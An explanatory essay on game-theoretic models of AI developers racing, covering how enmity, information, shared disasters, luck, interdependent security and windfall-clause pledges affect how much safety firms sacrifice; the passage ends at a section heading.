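# Does sharing risk between racing AI developers make the race more dangerous?

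## How a race reduces safety, and what developers can share

Companies that build advanced AI compete to be first, and safety precautions slow them down because they take time, money and computing power. Researchers have studied this pressure with formal models since at least 2013. Several proposed remedies involve sharing: the winner gives away part of its profits, developers insure one another, or the whole industry pays when one firm causes a catastrophe. All of these can be called "risk sharing", but they change a developer's incentives in different ways. Reducing what a developer loses if a rival wins gives it less reason to cut corners, while reducing what it loses in a disaster gives it more. Whether sharing risk makes the race more dangerous therefore depends on which risk the developers share and who takes it over.

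In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Other heads of American AI firms soon voiced support, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Fudenberg and Koh also name the obstacle: a company has little reason to hold back if it expects its competitors to keep going at full speed.

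Racing can reduce safety for two reasons. The first is that being careful costs money and may cause a company to lose the advantage of entering a market first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists data curation, testing and research into social effects among the expenses. It adds that the advantage of being first may turn out to be weak or absent in AI, which would also weaken the pressure to hurry. The second reason is time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an essay on the race towards artificial general intelligence, argues that hurried developers spend less time with systems at each level of capability, and so learn less about making them safe before the next level arrives. The model that follows includes only the first reason, in the simplest possible form.

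### The race as a game

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race as a small game that later authors have built on. Each of n developers has a capability c, which measures how fast it could build the technology with no precautions. Each then picks a safety level s between 0 and 1, the probability that its system causes no disaster if that developer wins. Safety reduces speed one for one, so a developer's score is c − s, and the highest score wins.

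If the winner's system proves safe, the winner receives 1 and every other developer receives 1 − e. Here e is enmity, which measures how bad a rival's safe victory is for a developer, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Enmity need not involve ill feeling. It is high for a firm that expects the winner to take the whole market and low for one that would keep a healthy business in second place.

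If the winner's system fails, everybody receives 0. Armstrong and colleagues had in mind a disaster that destroys all the value at stake. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, point out that the same payoffs could fit a lesser event, such as an accident that leads to a complete ban on the technology. Either way, the developers still race, even though they already share the disaster in the sense that it strikes all of them equally.

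Suppose that every developer knows every other's capability, and let Δ be the capability gap between the leader and the runner-up. At equal safety levels the leader wins. The runner-up can pass it only by taking fewer precautions: if the leader chooses s, the runner-up has to go just below s − Δ. A win on those terms is worth about s − Δ to it, because that is its chance of collecting the prize. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, the leader's chance of finishing safely times the value of second place. The runner-up is indifferent between the two when

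s − Δ = (1 − e)s,

which rearranges to es = Δ, and so to

s = Δ/e.

The leader can raise its safety only to this level, because the runner-up would prefer to overtake if the leader went higher. A lower level would add danger without benefiting the leader. Where the gap equals or exceeds the enmity, the leader can choose full safety, s = 1.

The intermediate line, es = Δ, shows the tradeoff for the runner-up. Overtaking moves the runner-up from second place to first, a gain of es, but adds Δ to the danger of a disaster that would ruin the runner-up too.

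In an invented case where the gap is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. That means a 60 percent chance of disaster, although either developer could have chosen to run no risk. Both start at full safety, with the leader ahead by 0.2. The runner-up cuts its safety to 0.79 and takes first place, which is worth 0.79 to it instead of 0.5. The leader cuts to 0.98 to retake the lead, and the runner-up then goes to 0.77. Each cut looks small and sensible to the developer that makes it. The cutting stops when the leader reaches 0.4, because the runner-up would have to drop below 0.2 to pass it, and second place behind a leader at 0.4 is already worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

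The runner-up loses, so its precautions are never used, but they still limit how safe the leader can be. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) give the runner-up's safety as (1 − e)Δ/e, which is 0.2 in this case. At that level the two scores are tied. The leader wins ties by convention, but it would fall behind if it added any precaution. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning no developer can gain by changing its choice alone.

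The race leaves both developers worse off. With full safety, the leader would have 1 and the runner-up 0.5; after the race, they can expect 0.4 and 0.2. Both would gain if the runner-up could credibly promise not to overtake, and that joint gain makes bargains between rivals conceivable.

### Average risk over many races

Nobody knows the gap in advance, so Armstrong and colleagues drew each developer's capability at random, evenly between 0 and a maximum µ, and averaged the danger over all the gaps that could result. A large µ describes a technology in which skill counts for much and skipped precautions for little. When µ is at least as large as e, the average probability of disaster is

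1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

For two developers, a maximum capability of 2 and enmity of 0.5, the average risk is 1 − 1.333 + 0.563, or about 23 percent. In 56 percent of such races, the gap is 0.5 or more and there is no danger. In the other 44 percent, which include the invented case with its gap of 0.2, the average risk is about 52 percent.

*Racing to the Precipice* also gives formulas for developers who know only their own capability and for developers who know nobody's capability, not even their own. The table uses all three formulas, with a maximum capability of 2.

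| Developers | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Higher enmity never lowers the risk, because it increases the gain from overtaking, as es = Δ shows. Adding developers usually raises the risk, because the best and second best of five draws tend to lie closer together than those of two.

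In the model, the race becomes more dangerous as developers learn more about their own and each other's capability, a result that surprised the model's inventors. A developer that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, cannot tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result. The cut would probably gain it nothing, and it would add danger in every case where the developer was going to win anyway. A developer that knows it has a close rival also knows that a small cut could change the result. When developers know only their own capability, the danger falls between these two cases, because only weak developers cut safety deeply, and a weak developer wins only if all the others are weak too.

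Two of these patterns have exceptions. When skill counts for little (a maximum capability of 0.5, with two developers and enmity 0.5), more openness lowers the risk, from 78 percent when each developer knows only its own capability to 67 percent when everyone's capabilities are known to all. When skill counts for a great deal, extra developers can make the race safer, provided each knows only its own capability. With a maximum capability of 5, going from two developers to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to just over 1 percent. In the abstract of the journal version of *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) offer their practical lessons on the condition that the results persist in more realistic models. The direction of enmity's effect is the most robust of these results, and the information result is much less robust.

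### Four things to share

The runner-up compares a gain of es with an added danger of Δ. Different proposals for sharing affect different parts of that comparison.

Developers can share the gains through prize sharing, which means any arrangement that narrows the difference between what the winner and the losers receive if no disaster occurs. One example is a windfall clause, a developer's advance promise to give away a set share of any extremely large profits from AI. Such a promise can work like a reduction in enmity, because it leaves less to gain by coming first. Bova and colleagues call this effect "risk sharing", which can be confusing because they mean the risk of losing the market to a competitor, and nobody in their scheme receives help after a disaster.

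Developers can also arrange for someone else to carry part of their losses from a disaster. A government bailout would do this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses the term "charity hazard" for how the prospect of a bailout distorts a firm's decisions. In the game, a bailout raises a developer's payoff after a disaster from 0 to c, the disaster cushion, which is a positive fraction of the prize. The developer may gain as much as before from overtaking, but it now loses less if the risk it takes to overtake ends in disaster.

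The word "share" has two nearly opposite meanings here. When Askell and colleagues list "shared downside" among the things that help companies cooperate, they mean that all the companies lose heavily if none of them is careful. This gives each company a reason to be careful, whereas a company has less reason to be careful if someone else bears part of its losses. An argument that switches between the two meanings can be made to support any conclusion.

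A third possibility is liability for accidents that other developers cause. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes to hold AI firms collectively liable for catastrophic damages, partly so that they will monitor one another. "Residual" refers to the harm that exceeds what the responsible firm can pay. That firm still pays all it can, so unlike a cushion, the rule adds a cost for the other firms without reducing the cost to the responsible one. The rule has no effect in the game as it stands, because nobody has any money left after a disaster, but it matters for catastrophes that bankrupt one firm and leave its rivals solvent.

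Finally, developers can share responsibility for safety itself, meaning that whether a disaster happens depends on the precautions of several of them. For example, if two laboratories both run hazardous tests during the race, the eventual loser's carelessness can ruin the winner. This sharing comes from the technology rather than a contract, and it can weaken each developer's motive for care, because a developer's own precautions provide only part of its protection. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the term "hazard externality" for a closely related problem, in which each laboratory gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds.

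### Rivals or an insurer, moral hazard or risk compensation

It also matters who covers a loss. When rivals share a risk, the developers who will pay are also in the race, and the agreement changes their incentives as well as those of the developer they cover. An outside insurer has no stake in who wins. It wants few claims and adequate premiums, and it can charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it.

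A mutual insurer, which its policyholders own, falls between the two. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, favours a specialised insurer for the leading developers, ideally a mutual. But in the game, rivals can cover one another's losses only if some of them still have money afterwards. If a disaster leaves everyone with 0, the pool has 0 too, and any money to cover the losses has to come from outside the race, if it can come from anywhere.

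The usual worry about any such cover is moral hazard, which means taking less care because part of the resulting harm falls on someone else. The term comes from nineteenth-century insurance, where its meaning was unclear from the start. *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback* (Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues, 2021) quotes a writer of 1885 who complained that it "involves rather a jumble of ideas than a definite perception". Some insurers used it to mean arson, others carelessness or bad character. Economists narrowed it to changes in behaviour that the insurance causes and the insurer does not detect. An owner who leaves out an expensive fire protection system because the building is insured is an example, even if he has no intention of burning it down.

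Risk compensation resembles moral hazard. It means acting more boldly because an action has become less likely to cause harm, as when a driver speeds up in a car with better brakes. The driver's loss in an accident hasn't shifted to anyone else. With moral hazard, a given action is as dangerous as before, but someone else bears part of the loss.

The invented race can illustrate risk compensation. Suppose a published discovery halves the chance of disaster at every level of precaution. If the leader kept its precautions at 0.4, the chance of disaster would drop from 60 to 30 percent. But the discovery also makes cutting corners less dangerous for the runner-up, since giving up 0.2 of precaution now adds only 0.1 to the chance of disaster. The runner-up will overtake whenever it has room to, and the leader is secure only at a precaution level of 0.2, where a rival with no precautions can at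 best draw even. The chance of disaster settles at 40 percent. The discovery still reduces the risk, but by 20 percentage points instead of 30, even though no insurer or bailout is involved.

How often people behave like this is unsettled. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), which summarises research on human biases to test language models for them, reports that a 2000 review by Hedlund found risk compensation in some settings but not in others. This depended largely on whether people noticed the safety measure, believed it had an effect, had a motive to change their behaviour and controlled the situation. Nearly all the research concerns personal injury and health, so it is weak evidence about companies, though a developer in a close race seems to have enough motive to change its behaviour.

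Moral hazard and risk compensation need different remedies. An insurer can reduce moral hazard with a deductible, which makes the insured bear part of the loss. This doesn't work against risk compensation, because the person taking the risk already bears the loss.

### What the game leaves out

The safety level of 0.4 is a measure for comparing arrangements, not a forecast. Armstrong and colleagues did not fit their quantities to real firms, and three of their simplifications directly affect how far the comparisons can be trusted.

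The game has only one round, in which developers choose their level of safety once and one of them wins. Real developers can watch one another and change course, and Askell and colleagues raise the possibility that the race might be a perpetual contest to stay ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms adjust their speed continuously. They race when the risk of disaster is low, but when it is high enough they can sustain restraint without outside enforcement. That kind of restraint cannot arise in a single-round game, so the game probably overstates the danger among developers who can observe each other well and have a lot to lose.

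The developer with the highest score is also certain to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption and replace it with a chance of winning that grows with the lead. They use the term "decisiveness" for how steeply that chance grows. In their model, races in which luck plays a larger part are usually safer, because cutting precautions adds less to the chance of winning. The finding that openness between close rivals is harmful holds only when decisiveness is high.

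The last assumption is that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. A trailing developer can therefore be reckless without hurting anyone, as long as it stays behind. Of the three assumptions, this one fits AI least well, because a laboratory in third place may be running dangerous experiments long before anyone has won.

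## When every developer suffers the disaster and safety depends on all of them

A large enough disaster would ruin every developer of a dangerous technology, so they share that risk even without an agreement. Sharing it makes each of them more careful. But each developer weighs only its own ruin against what it could gain by coming first, and ignores the harm to everyone else.

In the invented race, where the capability gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, first place is worth 1 and second place is worth 0.5. The runner-up takes the lead with its first cut, from full safety to 0.79, which adds 0.21 to the chance of disaster. It gains 0.5 by moving into first place and loses 0.21 to the added danger. The former leader loses 0.5 by falling to second place and another 0.105 to the added danger. The runner-up ignores both of the former leader's losses and comes out 0.29 ahead, even though the combined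 value of the two positions falls from 1.5 to about 1.19.

The 0.105 is the hazard externality. The 0.5 is a transfer from the leader to the runner-up. A developer that cared about its rival's safety as much as its own would still have that 0.5 as an incentive to race.

A worse disaster restrains the runner-up more. Suppose that a disaster leaves each developer at −D instead of 0. The extra danger of overtaking then costs the runner-up more, and the leader's safety becomes

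s = Δ(1 + D)/e.

With D = 1, the leader's safety in the invented race rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance of disaster drops from 60 to 20 percent. So a shared disaster can deter developers from cutting safety. But the formula multiplies the harm of the disaster by the capability gap. If the gap were 0.02, the same change would raise the leader's safety only from 0.04 to 0.08. A runner-up that is barely behind can pass the leader with a tiny cut in safety, which adds so little danger that even a terrible disaster does little to deter it. If the rivals are exactly equal, safety falls to 0 for any finite D.

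### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, examines rivals who are exactly equal. Two states can each deploy artificial general intelligence, and whichever does so first becomes the leader. The system is safe with probability s, which depends only on how long safety research has lasted and is the same for both. The leader pays a cost I and collects a value V if the system is safe. The follower collects nothing, in the simplest version, and both lose D if the system is unsafe. At the moment of deployment they can expect

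leader: sV − (1 − s)D − I

follower: −(1 − s)D.

The expected disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever sV exceeds I, however large D is.

Take invented figures of 10 for the cost, 0.5 for the chance of safety and 100 for the loss in a disaster. Leading beats following once the prize is worth more than 20, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". With a prize of 60, for example, the leader can expect to lose 30 and the follower 50, so each would rather lead. If the disaster costs 200 instead of 100, the upper threshold rises to 220 while the lower one stays at 20. A larger disaster therefore widens the range in which states deploy at an expected loss. (Tan's formal statement subtracts the thresholds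 in the wrong order, but the conclusion is right.)

In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence differs from the AI race because a state that refrains from a first strike preserves the peace and survives. The harm of nuclear war is therefore a reason against striking but not against waiting. In the AI race Tan describes, a state that waits still suffers the disaster its rival causes.

Concern about the disaster can even speed up the race. Suppose each state believes that its own system has a 0.5 chance of being safe and its rival's only 0.4. If the disaster would mean a loss of 100, each state expects to lose 10 more by following than by leading, which lowers the threshold for deploying from 20 to 0. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited accident that persuades everyone that the danger is real, would not slow the race unless it led to new rules on liability or on sharing the prize. It would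 speed up the race if each state thought its own system was the safer one.

All this depends on which alternatives a state compares. With a prize of 60, a state loses 30 by leading and 50 by following, but if neither state deploys, both stay at 0. A state that could count on its rival to wait would wait too. Tan leaves this possibility aside because the race is already under way, so each side assumes the other will accelerate. A 2025 RAND Corporation study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon examines the choice before a race is under way. According to Tan, it finds that mutual restraint can be stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. The two results are compatible because restraint is possible in the suicide region, but only between states that expect it of each other.

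Tan also assumes that safety comes only with time and that neither state can choose to be more careful than the other. When developers choose their own precautions, the size of the disaster matters again, as it did in the formula above. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise find that races become safer, or at least no more dangerous, when participants have more to lose from a disaster. They add that a participant who cares less about a disaster also makes its rivals less careful, because they have to keep up with it.

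### Luck, and the loser's precautions

Emery-Xu and colleagues bring both luck and the loser's precautions into the basic race. A lead in performance gives a developer only a chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)).

The number m, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead improves a developer's chance of winning. At m = 0, the race is a coin toss. A developer with a lead of 0.2 wins 73 percent of the time at m = 5 and 88 percent of the time at m = 10, and its chance of winning approaches 100 percent as m grows.

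Luck in who wins can remove most of the temptation to cut corners. In the invented race, the runner-up gains 0.29 from its first cut in safety when the best performer always wins, but only about 0.01 at a decisiveness of 5.

Emery-Xu and colleagues see this pattern in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government went on to spend heavily and accept more risk. The example fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because the United States entered the war in December 1941, so enmity rose over the same period and could explain the change equally well.

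To let the loser's precautions count, Emery-Xu and colleagues define overall safety as a weighted sum:

overall safety = γ × winner's safety + (1 − γ) × loser's safety.

A weight γ of 1 on the winner's safety gives the basic race, and a weight of 0.5 makes both developers' safety count equally. Lower values of γ suit technologies that require a series of hazardous tests. In the model, danger rises as weight moves from the winner to the loser.

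The loser tends to be the less careful developer. In the invented race, the leader settles at a safety level of 0.4 and the runner-up at 0.2. If both levels count equally, overall safety is their average, 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 70 percent even if neither developer changes its behaviour.

Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a selection effect, and it takes another form when developers know only their own capability. A weak developer that expects to lose then has a reason to be careful, because its own precautions protect the value of finishing second. The most reckless developers are instead those of moderately high capability, which also raises the danger because they win more often than weak ones.

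The other reason is that each developer's precautions provide only part of its protection. Suppose again that both start at full safety and the runner-up cuts to 0.79. With equal weights, overall safety drops only to 0.895, because the other developer's precautions still count for half. Overtaking is now worth 0.895 to the runner-up instead of 0.79, so it has more reason to cut. The other developer can reason the same way.

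Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a public-good effect. It resembles moral hazard because developers take less care, but nobody has taken over anyone else's loss.

Their formula for developers who know nobody's capability, including their own, shows how large this effect can be. Where safety is below its maximum, moving weight to the loser multiplies it by

1 − e(1 − γ).

With equal weights, developers choose the same safety level as in the basic race if there is no enmity, a level one quarter lower if enmity is 0.5, and half the level if enmity is 1. Enmity matters because a losing developer's precautions have protected a rival's victory. A developer that values that victory as much as its own has no reason to take fewer precautions.

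The case in which everyone knows all the capabilities has no such formula, so Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated it. With enmity of 0.9 and decisiveness of 5 or 10, the danger rose steadily as weight moved to the loser. Enmity did the most harm when decisiveness and the loser's weight were both high.

Pollution offers a rough parallel. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research by Sandler, who found that states have cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxide emissions since 1985. More of a country's sulphur than of its nitrogen oxides falls on its own territory, so it keeps more of the benefit of cutting sulphur. The comparison supports the public-good effect but not the selection effect, since countries do not pollute to win a single prize.

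### How much of the race comes from the shared danger

Gan uses a model of three AI laboratories to try to separate two reasons for racing. Rivals might race only because each ignores the danger to the others, in which case making them count that danger would be enough to slow them down. It would not be enough if they raced mainly for the prize.

The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three laboratories chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its systems more capable. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but also prolongs exposure to systems that are already dangerous. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three have at stake. A laboratory that arrives early is more likely, but not certain, to win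 a commercial prize.

Racing laboratories spend 50 percent of their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The common rule that maximises their joint payoff would cut the research share to 0.06 percent, lengthen the time to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 5.8 percent. If a rule could delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best one would take 30 months and leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

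Gan explains the difference with a "hurdle", the amount by which one more month of delay must reduce the hazard before a laboratory will accept it. Hazard here is a running total from which the probability of catastrophe follows, and a reduction of 1 percent a month takes 0.01 off that total. Under a common rule the hurdle is r, the monthly rate at which laboratories discount later profits. For a racing laboratory it is

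Nr + κ(N − 1)w,

where N is the number of laboratories, w is the prize's share of everything they have at stake, and κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning. Gan sets r at 0.25 percent, w at one half and κ at 7.5 percent a month, so that a head start of one year multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5.

A laboratory that arrives one month earlier gains 2.75 percent, of which 0.25 points come from discounting and 2.5 from better odds of winning the prize. If it speeds up alone, it adds only a third of the hazard that all three would add together. It therefore accepts a month of delay only if the same delay by all three would reduce the hazard by at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. Of this, 0.25 points come from discounting, 0.5 from the hazard externality and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. The common rule requires a reduction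 of only 0.25 percent, because it includes the danger to all three laboratories and because changes in their odds cancel out.

Gan removes the two forces one at a time to see how much of the difference in risk each accounts for. If the prize no longer depends on speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each laboratory is instead first made to count all the hazard that its research adds, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the forces multiply. A laboratory that counts a third of the hazard acts as if every gain from speed, including the gain from the contest, were three times as large.

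Gan repeats the calculation for a less dangerous technology, with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed.

| Chance of catastrophe when racing | Under the common rule | Contest's share of the gap, removed first | Removed second | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5.8% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 3.8% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

On average, the contest accounts for more of the gap when the technology is very dangerous, and the hazard externality accounts for more when it is less dangerous. A month of delay removes less hazard when the danger is lower, so a smaller prize is enough to make a laboratory hurry. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality alone would push laboratories past the 50 percent research share.

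These percentages partly reflect Gan's assumptions. Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend 50 percent on capability research, then chose the value of κ that produces this result. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and Gan presents them as illustrative. The work is also a single-author preprint. The finding that each force strengthens the other is more dependable, because it follows from the structure of the model and doesn't depend on these particular numbers.

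In the model, the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of racing laboratories, from 53 percent with two to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. One laboratory can do little alone. If one of three slows to the common rule's pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would bring.

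### Safety audits and open publication

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with the American president on 29 September 2026. The companies committed themselves to internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, contains no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. In Gan's model, the companies race as fast under the accord as before, because each still gains as much from hurrying.

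The accord could still reduce the danger if the audits led laboratories to do more safety research. If every laboratory raised its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, even though capability research would also rise, to 75 percent of computing power. A common rule on speed, with the same amount of safety research, would lower the chance to 4.1 percent.

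If the audits instead made safety research more productive, the laboratories would race faster, which would cancel between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. This partial offset is risk compensation, as in the earlier example of a safety discovery. The model does not cover how well the audits would work, so it cannot show whether the accord is worthwhile.

Open publication would remove both forces in the model without any limit on speed. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same knowledge and none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would also disappear, because a laboratory's extra research would still endanger its rivals but would also help them arrive sooner. With three equal laboratories, each would cause a third of the extra hazard and a third of the extra speed, and all would share both. Each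 laboratory would then face the same balance of gain and danger as the whole industry, so it would choose the pace of the common rule.

The basic race became more dangerous when developers learned one another's capabilities, but they learned only how far ahead their rivals were and could not use their rivals' work. In Gan's model, by contrast, publication removes the lead.

Real publication would fall short of this ideal. A laboratory that delays publication keeps its head start until it publishes, and one that keeps some research private can still use it to race. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out. Because the catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, the calculation also omits the harm outsiders could do by misusing what the laboratories publish.

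### Interdependent security

The economists Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, study a similar problem outside AI, in which one firm's safety depends on the precautions of others. In their main example, an airline can screen the bags that its own passengers check in but has no time to screen bags that arrive from other airlines. In 1988 terrorists checked in a bomb in Malta, and it passed through Frankfurt to London without inspection before it destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie.

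In their numerical example, two airlines each face a possible loss of 1,000. An airline that does not screen has a 20 percent chance of suffering this loss from its own baggage and exposes the other airline to a 10 percent chance of it. Screening costs 185 and removes both of these risks. Each airline's expected cost also depends on whether the other screens.

| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not screen |
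|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | 185 | 285 |
| This airline does not screen | 200 | 280 |

Screening saves this airline 15 if the other airline screens, but costs it 5 more than doing nothing if the other does not. Screening is worth less in the second case because the airline may lose its plane to a bomb in the other's baggage anyway, and a second bomb would add no further loss. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both airlines screen and one in which neither does. Both airlines prefer the first, but if neither is screening, neither will start alone.

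This differs from the weighted sum in the technology race, where a developer's precautions added the same amount to overall safety whatever its rival did. Here one firm's carelessness reduces the value of another's care, and the effect can grow with the number of careless firms. Suppose a precaution is worth 200 to a firm with no careless rivals, and each careless rival has a separate 10 percent chance of ruining it. The precaution is then worth 180 with one careless rival, about 118 with five and about 24 with twenty.

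The same dependence can also lead both airlines to screen. If one commits to screening, it risks only an extra 5, and the other then saves 15 by following. Once both screen, each pays 185 instead of 280. In a later, more general paper also called *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther (2004) study how a few firms can "tip" a whole group in this way. They prove that the smallest coalition able to do so is also the cheapest.

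Tipping can happen only if one firm's precautions make precautions more worthwhile for the others, which is not true of every shared danger. Heal and Kunreuther contrast baggage screening with vaccination, where a fully protected person is safe from everyone else. Each vaccination lowers the danger to unvaccinated people, so they have less reason to get vaccinated. Research can have a similar effect, because firms that expect to learn from a rival's discoveries have less reason to pay for their own research.

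AI safety has features of both. As with baggage screening, a laboratory gains less from its own precautions if a careless rival may cause a catastrophe anyway. But a laboratory that can copy its rivals' published safety research may do less of its own. An appeal to common danger could therefore encourage laboratories to take precautions while discouraging them from paying for safety research.

The airlines also have no race to win. Suppose an airline that skips screening while its rival screens can turn its planes around faster and take business worth 20 from the rival. Skipping then costs it a net 180, less than the 185 that screening costs, so the safe equilibrium disappears and a coalition that starts screening can no longer give others a reason to follow. If the stolen business were worth 10, the safe equilibrium would survive. Shared danger can lead these airlines to screen only if each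 expects the other to screen and the gain from being the only one to skip it is smaller than the 15 that each saves by screening.

In the invented AI race, the developers can stay at full safety only if Δ(1 + D) is at least e. With a gap (Δ) of 0.2 and enmity (e) of 0.5, the difference between winning and suffering a disaster must be at least 2.5 times the value of the prize. With a gap of 0.02, it must be at least 25 times. A company can lose only what it owns, so if only financial losses counted, a firm in the closer race would have to be worth 24 times the prize before it started. Shared exposure to disaster could restrain such close rivals only if the people in charge also gave great weight to losses outside the company's accounts, including their own lives.

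## Giving away or dividing the winner's gains

The threat of disaster does little to restrain rivals who are nearly level, so developers could try to reduce the benefit of taking the lead. In the invented race, the runner-up overtakes because first place is worth 1 and second place only 0.5. A promise by the winner to give away part of its profits lowers the value of first place, and also raises the value of second place if the money goes to something the runner-up values too.

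### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed such a promise. AI firms would commit to donating a large part of any profits that only an economically transformative breakthrough in AI could bring. They would make this commitment before any of them had a serious prospect of earning such profits. The proposal aimed to help workers who lose their jobs to automation, reduce inequality, keep societies stable and strengthen the expectation that AI should serve everyone. Safety in a race was not among its aims.

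The amount owed is calculated like an income tax, with brackets based on the firm's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year.

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share owed of the profits in that bracket |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a firm makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes $488 billion, just under 10 percent of its profit. The top rate of 50 percent applies only to profit in the highest bracket, so a firm would always owe less than half of its profit.

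The promise costs little when a firm makes it, because a windfall is so unlikely. For a firm with a 1 percent chance of a windfall, O'Keefe and colleagues put the present value of the expected cost at about $650 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Discounting at the 10 percent a year they mention gives a figure closer to $1 billion. Their legal argument also relies on this low expected cost, because American courts judge a corporate gift by what managers could expect when they promised it. Stock options show how far the eventual cost can differ from the expected one. The options Facebook granted its chief executive in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million, later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax.

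### How a pledge changes the race

Bova and colleagues put the clause into the basic race with two new quantities. The pledged share, τ, is the fraction of the prize that the winner gives away. Donation enmity, g, measures how bad it is for a developer when part of the prize goes to the chosen causes, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as losing it in a disaster). If no disaster occurs, the two places are then worth

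winner: (1 − τ) + τ(1 − g) = 1 − τg

loser: (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − g) = 1 − τg − (1 − τ)e.

The donation is worth the same to both, so it drops out of the difference between them, which is (1 − τ)e. Dividing this difference by the winner's payoff gives the enmity that now drives the race:

effective enmity = e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τg).

Suppose the developers in the invented race pledge half the prize and have a donation enmity of 0.25. First place is then worth 0.875 and second place 0.625, so effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.29. With a capability gap of 0.2, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 30 percent. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.61, and the runner-up's from 0.2 to 0.44. A pledge of two thirds would raise the leader's safety to 1.

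The pledge also makes winning less profitable, but in this game that does not make the developers less careful to avoid a disaster. The pledge multiplies the values of first and second place by the same factor, 1 − τg, and a disaster is worth 0 with or without it. The values of overtaking and staying behind therefore shrink by the same proportion, so the runner-up's choice between them does not change. If a disaster left developers below 0, the smaller prize would make them more careful, because the loss would be larger relative to the prize.

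The same pledge also helps on average when nobody knows the gap in advance. With two developers and a maximum capability of 2, the formula of Armstrong and colleagues shows the average disaster risk falling from about 23 percent to about 14 percent. Each developer's expected payoff rises from about 0.58 to 0.65. All of this gain comes from avoiding disasters, because with these figures first and second place are together worth 1.5 whether or not the winner gives anything away.

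The gain goes to the loser, whose payoff, averaged over all gaps, rises from 0.39 to 0.54, while the winner's falls from 0.77 to 0.76. A developer that cannot tell whether it will win or lose has good reason to sign, and this is what Bova and colleagues mean by risk sharing.

The original proposal, however, would never require a pledge as large as half the prize. A firm that earned $5 trillion would pay just under 10 percent, and a pledge of that size would lower the average risk only from 23 to 21 percent.

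### When developers would sign

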